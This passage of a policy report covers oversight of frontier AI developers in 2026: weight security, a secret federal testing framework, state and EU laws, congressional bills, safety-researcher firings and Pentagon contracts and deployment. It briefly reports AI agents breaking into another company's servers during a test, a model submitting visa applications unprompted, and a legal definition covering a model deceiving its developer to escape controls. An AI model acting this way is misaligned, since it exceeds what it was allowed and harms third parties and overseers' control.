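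But Cocks needed little more than paper, whereas a lab that learns a rival's training method also needs the chips, data and engineers to use it. A company ahead in both methods and computing may therefore keep its lead longer than GCHQ did. The case also can't show how often secrecy succeeds, because outsiders don't know about secret discoveries that no one has repeated.

Companies have a strong incentive to keep their methods secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A lab that kept a year of such progress to itself could match its rivals with about a third of their compute. Much of this progress, though, came while labs were publishing their ideas and building on one another's work.

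### Protecting weights from theft

Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are large files in known places. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. If a data center limited outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy it.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual scale for judging this protection in a 2024 RAND report. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

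| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group planning for SL5, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets computers run only approved programs, and its limits on outgoing data were a step toward another. Both estimates come from outsiders, because companies reveal little about their defenses. If the estimates are right, the labs can probably keep out criminals but not a determined Chinese or Russian intelligence agency.

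The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since a skilled thief would try to go unnoticed and a company might not announce a theft. After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023, the company told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI's reasons for not telling the public were that the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to have no government ties.

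In 2026, on the day Anthropic launched the restricted program for Mythos Preview, a group of unauthorized users reached the model through access the company had given a contractor. They could use the model, but there is no report that they copied its weights.

The companies' published plans don't go much further than SL3 or SL4. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* notes that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not aim to stop state programs that specifically target the company, or insiders who can request access to systems that process weights. SL5 would slow research, so a company that adopted it alone would risk falling behind. Preparing for it could also take years.

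Classified programs already have many of the tools needed to protect model weights, but labs would find them hard to adopt. Thiergart argues that clearances take too long, that strict compartments would make research unproductive, and that few engineers would move to a remote data center. Many lab staff are also not US citizens. A defense program would have accepted these drawbacks from the start. It would probably have protected its weights better but had fewer people to improve them.

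Competitors can learn from a model through ordinary use, even if its weights are perfectly protected. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way. Trade secret law may offer little protection, because it generally allows people to study a product they can lawfully use. The agencies emphasized breaches of the American developers' terms of use and attempts to avoid detection.

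### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Government and company secrecy began to overlap in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

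Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the agency need not tell them the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The order also promises to protect the companies' confidential information and intellectual property. The Freedom of Information Act exempts both classified information and trade secrets, so an outsider who requests an evaluation under the act could be refused on either ground. A company might be unable to publish its own result if the government had classified it.

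The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had finished on time but did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington to review it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August on these "secret safety measures" and on lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

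Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected on X to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller labs objected on commercial grounds, because a company that has read the rules can prepare a model for review while its competitors have to guess (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document.

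There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since the tests may include unrepaired software flaws and developers could train their models on any questions that became public. The case for hiding the review procedure, or what the government does when a model crosses the threshold, is much weaker. OpenAI publishes its own danger thresholds and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. Semafor compared the framework with drug approvals and car safety tests, which nobody would trust if the whole process were secret. It suspected, however, that the government had little to hide because it had not yet worked out how to test the models.

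The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI publicly signed a separate four-point plan with the White House for independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

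## Who can inspect and restrain a private developer

The four-point plan of September 2026 was a set of promises because Congress had given nobody the power to require most of its measures. A company that trains a model with its own money does not need Congress to approve new funding every year, as a defense program does.

### How a defense program answers to Congress

Each year the Pentagon sends Congress a budget with a written justification for every research line. The armed services committees authorize programs, and the appropriations committees provide the money. Both sets of committees question officials, behind closed doors if the work is classified. Before starting one of its most secret programs, the Pentagon must normally notify these committees and wait 30 days. The defense secretary can waive some of the reporting and tell only the committees' leaders about the program.

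Two sets of investigators help Congress check what it hears, though neither can cancel a program. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can subpoena documents from contractors. The defense secretary can halt an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds but has to tell Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and tracks the cost, schedule and test results of major weapons.

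These investigators' independence depends on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, DARPA set up an office to find terrorists by analyzing data. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran it. Its main project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to search many databases at once for patterns that might reveal a planned attack. The data might have included private records of travel, purchases and medical treatment.

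Newspapers took up the story of DARPA's Total Information Awareness program in November 2002. In February 2003 Congress gave the administration 90 days to explain the program or lose the research money, and barred its use on Americans unless Congress passed another law allowing it. DARPA delivered a report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. In July two senators publicized another project from the same DARPA office, a market in which traders could have bet on events such as assassinations in the Middle East. The Pentagon canceled the market almost immediately, and John Poindexter, who ran the office, resigned. In September Congress cut off the program's money and closed the office.

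The inspector general reported in December that DARPA had not formally assessed how the program would affect people's privacy. The finding was useful but came more than two months after Congress had acted. Reporters and a few senators had done more than the auditors to stop the program.

A classified annex to the law that ended the program also let some of its tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the program had moved to a research office linked to the NSA, under new names. So Congress could stop a public program within a year of the first headlines, but the public could not tell how much of the work continued.

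### Which of these tools reach a company

If a lab had built the same system with investors' money, Congress would have had to pass a new law to stop it, either with the president's signature or over a veto. Congress can stop a defense program by refusing to fund it, so disagreement in Washington tends to hurt defense programs but leaves private companies free to carry on.

Congress can refuse to buy a company's products, but the threat is weak. Nine AI firms received $5.8 billion from the Pentagon in the last fiscal year. Even if all of it had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be less than 5 percent of their combined revenue run rate.

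GAO and the inspector general can examine work that the government pays a company to do. A contract usually gives GAO access to company records that directly concern the contract, and an other transaction agreement for a prototype generally must provide the same access if payments exceed $5 million. Neither body has a general right to inspect a training run that the government did not pay for. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to companies.

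Congress can investigate private firms through hearings and subpoenas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer. But a committee has to know what to ask, and it usually starts asking after something has gone wrong.

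Kim argues that governments can still set the conditions under which a technology enters society, and uses genetically modified crops as the model. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to compete with biotechnology firms. The comparison works for products that companies sell, but less well for dangers that arise before a release, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

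### Voluntary testing and the order of June 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main civilian tester of AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

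In 2025, CAISI staff testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent found two security flaws that together could have let an attacker take over computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But no law requires a developer to submit a model for testing, or to delay a release if CAISI finds a problem.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second tester, the NSA, to assess AI models' hacking abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order's duties fall almost entirely on agencies rather than developers. The Treasury, for example, had 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to give the government early access, and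 outsiders cannot sue to enforce it.

Two days after the signing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called models such as Anthropic's Mythos "cyber weapons". *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies had to be "careful and thoughtful". If the Pentagon had ordered such a weapon, an official in his post would have had a contract and a test plan to rely on.

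In practice the government has been less passive than the order suggests. Later that June, for example, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Hashim and colleagues even describe a proposed licensing law as formalizing what the administration already does. Officials therefore have considerable power over a release, but they use it case by case, and a company cannot easily show that it has met an unpublished standard.

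### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a general American law on frontier models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most to do:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on risks and safety tests with each new frontier model
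- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains the idea behind the law. Companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, but it makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The aim is to collect facts for later and better-informed rules. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how small this field is.)

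If a company breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much revenue in about ten minutes. The company probably fears bad publicity more than the fine, and a published framework gives officials and journalists a standard to hold it to.

The definition of an incident is a larger weakness. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, although it also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, so a lawyer could dispute whether OpenAI had to report it. Ziosi urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

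Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. Large developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and risk fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

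These laws have survived despite hostility in Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried mainly to override the states' safety laws until the announcement of Mythos in April, when its attitude changed remarkably.

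### The European Union

The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

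Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Commission therefore has more formal power over American frontier models than any US federal regulator. A fine can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's current rate of sales, 3 percent would be about $1.5 billion.

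The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private firm operates them. It covers a chatbot that OpenAI sells to the European public, but not a targeting system that a contractor builds on the same model solely for an army. OpenAI would still have to assess the general model's risks, but the Commission would have no authority under the act over how the army used the model.

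### The task force of October 2026

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, on 4 October. It began by telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this instruction to an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

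At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and began a 120-day period that would end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

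In early December it set deadlines for the companies' September promises. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are each to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

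Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the audits remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also hire their own auditors. Public companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. AI auditors also lack settled methods. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

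The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and Michael is one of three vice chairs. The people supervising the labs thus include senior officials of agencies that buy the labs' models. These officials understand the technology's military uses, but they also have a reason to want capable models quickly.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has been slower to act. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the suspension made it worse than nothing. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would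 have required audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By early December there were three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

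| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government standards before release or internal use |

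The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals that would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Because it covers internal use, it comes closest to addressing the kind of accident OpenAI had in July. Its main defect is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once.

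Government evaluators would be harder for a company to influence than auditors it had hired, but there would have to be enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an earlier proposal for mandatory tests would be enforceable only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that a government service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

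Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Until one of these bills passes, the government depends heavily on what people inside the companies are willing and able to tell it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the case was public by early October 2026.

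The three fired employees gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained the objection further. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

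OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and the accounts could both be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the punishment. METR could examine the July attack only because OpenAI allowed it to.

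SB 53 gives limited help in such cases. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not list outside evaluators, such as METR, among those recipients. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors who report dangers connected with a Pentagon contract to a member of Congress, GAO or an inspector general. No equivalent federal law specifically protects employees who report concerns about a model the company trained with its own money.

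Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They could only request this protection, not require it.

### When a private model enters classified use

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on classified networks. Most of the rules described above do not apply there. The EU act excludes systems built only for the military. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. METR and university researchers cannot test systems they are not cleared to see, and the developer might not see how officials use its model.

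The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, sets the rules for using AI in national security. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law and forbids unlawful surveillance. It orders agencies to test AI systems and to write standard methods for doing so, but to publish those methods only "where appropriate". Some of the rules belong in a classified annex.

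The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects troops from losing a tool in the middle of an operation. It also removes a check, since a developer that discovered a dangerous fault, or a use it thought illegal, could not switch the model off without approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not mention telling Congress.

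The new memorandum replaced a Biden administration memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which included a public list of forbidden uses of AI, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum has no such list, but it ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

The older tools of defense oversight apply again here because the government is now spending its own money. The intelligence and armed services committees can ask for closed briefings, and Congress's defense law for 2026 includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Cleared auditors can examine what an agency did with a model, but finding out why the model behaved as it did is harder. If a model on a secret network led an analyst to the wrong person, the inspector general could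 read the analyst's messages, but the company would still hold the training records. If it resisted a subpoena, the inspector general would have to persuade a judge that those records were part of a Pentagon matter.

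## How the US military buys and installs frontier models

The Pentagon's main deals with frontier AI companies use a type of agreement that Congress created for research and prototypes, separate from ordinary contracts. Congress created it partly because the usual rules had kept many software companies from selling to the military.

### Why software companies stayed away

A product that only a military would buy, such as a submarine, has no market price, so the government often pays the builder's costs plus a profit and has to know what those costs are. On large contracts of this kind, companies must follow federal cost accounting standards, which govern how they divide expenses such as rent or an engineer's salary among their customers. Government auditors can check the books. Established defense firms have whole departments for this work, but a software company whose engineers improve one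 product for all its customers has no natural way to calculate the Pentagon's share of their time. The rules largely exempt commercial products, but a company that adapts its product for the military may need a lawyer to find out whether the exemption still applies.

Companies also worry about losing control of their software. Under the standard defense rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, officials can change the code and give it to anyone, including the developer's competitors. If the company paid part, officials can generally share the code only for government purposes, and that limit normally lapses after five years. The government usually gets commercial software under the developer's own license. But if a lab trains a model with its own money and then adjusts the weights under a Pentagon contract, it would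 want to settle beforehand who may use the new weights, because they contain nearly everything it paid for in the original training.

The Pentagon has good reason to want broad intellectual property rights, since it may need to repair a system long after the supplier has lost interest. In August 2025 it issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the department wants enough rights to maintain and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. But the more firmly officials insist on this, the more likely they are to put off the companies they hope to attract. The article calls the department's strategies "conflicted" and reports mixed results from attempts under several presidents to bring Silicon Valley companies into defense work.

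Awarding a large competitive contract can also take more than a year, and a losing bidder can then protest to the GAO, which has 100 days to decide. Labs now replace their best models every few months, so a contract for a particular model could easily be out of date before anyone signs it.

Palantir, a data analytics company, had to sue the Army in 2016 to get its product considered. The Army planned to pay a contractor to develop a new system for intelligence analysts. A judge ruled that the Army had violated a 1994 law by not properly checking whether a commercial product would meet its needs. Palantir later won a contract for the system.

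### How an other transaction agreement works

An other transaction agreement avoids most of these rules because it is legally not a procurement contract. Congress first let DARPA use such agreements for research in 1989, and extended the authority to prototypes in the 1990s. The Pentagon can use one for a prototype if a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part. A nontraditional contractor is generally a company that has had no defense contract with full cost accounting coverage in the past year, a test an AI lab can easily meet. Traditional contractors can qualify in other ways, such as by getting at least a third of the project's funding from outside the federal government.

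A typical agreement goes through four steps:

1. **Request.** Officials publish a problem they want to solve, without a detailed specification. Companies answer with a short paper or a demonstration.
2. **Negotiation.** Officials choose one or more companies and bargain over the terms, including payment, data and intellectual property. The standard clauses apply only if both sides want them.
3. **Prototype.** The company builds something new or adapts what it already sells. The government often pays a fixed sum as the company reaches each milestone.
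4. **Follow-on production.** If officials held a competition at the start and the prototype succeeded, they can buy the product in quantity without holding another.

A company can make real money at the fourth step, but the Pentagon has mishandled it before. In 2018 the Army gave a small firm, REAN Cloud, a production agreement worth up to $950 million after a prototype worth a few million. The Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million, but Oracle still protested. GAO ruled for Oracle because the original agreement had not provided for production and REAN had not finished the whole prototype. AI companies now pay attention to whether their prototype agreements provide for production. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its 2025 project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

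Officials give up some protection in return for speed. Without standard cost data, they are less able to judge whether a price is fair, and one small competition can lead to a very large purchase.

### What AI companies told Bowne

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, asked business decision-makers at AI firms what they thought of the Pentagon as a customer. Bowne, an American military lawyer, wrote the study as a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide. Bowne surveyed firms that differed in size, location and experience of defense work, then interviewed some of the participants to find out why they held their views. Among other things, Bowne asked how much firms cared about quick contract awards, contact with the product's users, and the freedom to negotiate intellectual property. Other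 questions covered whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and were comfortable with lethal uses.

The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracts. They preferred agreements they could negotiate and revise as the work went on, and disliked fixed requirements and regulations that commercial customers don't impose. Bowne concluded that contract law and procurement practice were among the biggest obstacles to attracting the firms.

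To explain this, Bowne borrowed social exchange theory, which holds that people enter and stay in relationships when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and compare well with the alternatives. In Bowne's version, "optimal buyer theory", a firm judges the Pentagon as it would any other customer. Bowne recommended that officials get training in other transaction agreements and use them more, and that Congress broaden the authority to use them.

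The study is good evidence of what firms say they want, but it did not test whether better contracts lead more firms to work with the Pentagon. Firms that had already ruled out such work may also have been less willing to answer questions about it. Bowne finished the study in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has far better alternatives to defense work than most AI firms had then. Anthropic already had an other transaction agreement when it got into a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over permitted uses, which a faster or simpler contract would not have settled.

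### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon announced an other transaction agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not specify which missions would use these workflows.

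The $200 million was a ceiling, and the first payments were much smaller. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Google at the start, or 1 percent of the total, according to the award notice reprinted in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement, even after the Pentagon extended it by a year to June 2027, and nearly the same figure for Anthropic's. The database may well omit later or classified payments, but even the full $200 million would equal about a day and a half of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026.

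Officials said little at first about how they would test the results. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center, told DefenseScoop that they should have been more open. He thought they could at least have confirmed that they would work with the four companies to understand how each tests its models.

More details came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies were to build prototypes, not just sell access to a chatbot. The prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses that ranged from combat and intelligence to logistics. All four agreements also provide for the companies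 and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

OpenAI's records are the most detailed. One of its tasks was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", which the paperwork does not explain, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). One released version also mentions how often the models refuse requests. A government lawyer first confirmed that version as the signed contract, then took this back, and OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was only a draft. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. Under it, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and help government staff install and use the system. They can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region such as the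 Middle East.

Many of the pages are heavily redacted. In the February amendment, censors blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight" and the text about refining Mission Models. The records for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, which might include one.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Biddle, said this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. However, business software companies commonly send engineers to their customers, and Palantir built much of its company that way. The records also mostly describe plans. They show that OpenAI agreed to put engineers in military headquarters, but not how many went or what they did there.

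### From the company to a soldier's screen

The military's classified networks are separate from the public internet, so soldiers can't use the public version of ChatGPT for classified questions. Someone has to install a copy of the model on those networks.

The process usually begins with a cloud provider. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have sold computing to the Pentagon since late 2022 under a joint contract worth up to $9 billion, and they run isolated data centers for secret work. The lab supplies the model's weights, and staff with clearances load them onto chips in those data centers. A company other than the lab can sell access to the model. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* describes how Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to government customers through its own cloud, and argues that this gave OpenAI income while letting it deny responsibility for controversial uses.

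The next step is accreditation. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Assessors check a long list of controls, such as how the provider encrypts data, who can log in and how quickly staff repair flaws. A Pentagon official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an "authority to operate". The review is mainly about whether an intruder could steal data or disrupt the system, so a model that gives analysts wrong answers could still pass.

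The model then has to reach the right network. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material. Because neither connects directly to the lab's computers, staff have to move each new version across under strict controls, and assessors may have to examine it again. Users on classified networks therefore tend to get new models later than the public does.

Many military users reach the model only through software from an integrator, a company that builds a supplier's model into a military system. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone video project that Google left in 2018. It shows satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports in one display. When an officer types a question, software of this kind finds relevant records the officer is allowed to see, sends them to the model with the question, and displays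 the answer.

Claude reached many of its classified users through Palantir. Palantir already had approval for classified operations, and Anthropic agreed to integrate its models with Palantir's technology, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Pentagon also used Claude to analyze images and other intelligence under the separate $200 million pilot agreement. An integrator saves a lab with few government staff years of work, but it also places another company between the lab and the people who use its model.

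By early 2026, Maven was helping US forces in the war in Iran to find targets and rank them in real time, with Claude built in, according to a Washington Post report cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is a cut from about 4,000 working hours to four. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his comparison leaves out how many of the planned strikes would hit the wrong target, which matters more as one person approves more of them.

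### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon has a separate service for unclassified work, called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By February 2026 the department reported more than a million users, although that count includes people who tried it only once.

Officials had said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. The Pentagon announced in February that it would add ChatGPT, but ChatGPT and Grok did not become available there until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes part of the wait to months of security testing. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared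 for data up to Impact Level 5.

The military's version, ChatGPT Mil, lets people chat, upload files, organize work into projects and build custom assistants for routine jobs such as filling out travel forms. The Pentagon expects them to use it mostly for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Users disagree about how useful GenAI.mil is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, says they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This second official complains that GenAI.mil has no API for other software, cannot work inside an email inbox, and does not let users build agents.

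The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate. The remark about agents also needs qualifying, because a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July 2026. Still, the problem is real. The models on GenAI.mil may be nearly as good as the public ones, but if they can't open a user's mail or work with other programs, people have to copy text back and forth. The Pentagon has good reason to connect such tools slowly, since an agent with access to an inbox could leak or delete its contents.

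### Replacing Claude

Until early 2026, the Pentagon depended on one company, Anthropic, for its most sensitive work. Its model Claude was at first the only frontier model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Currier, 2026). On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on security grounds. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026).

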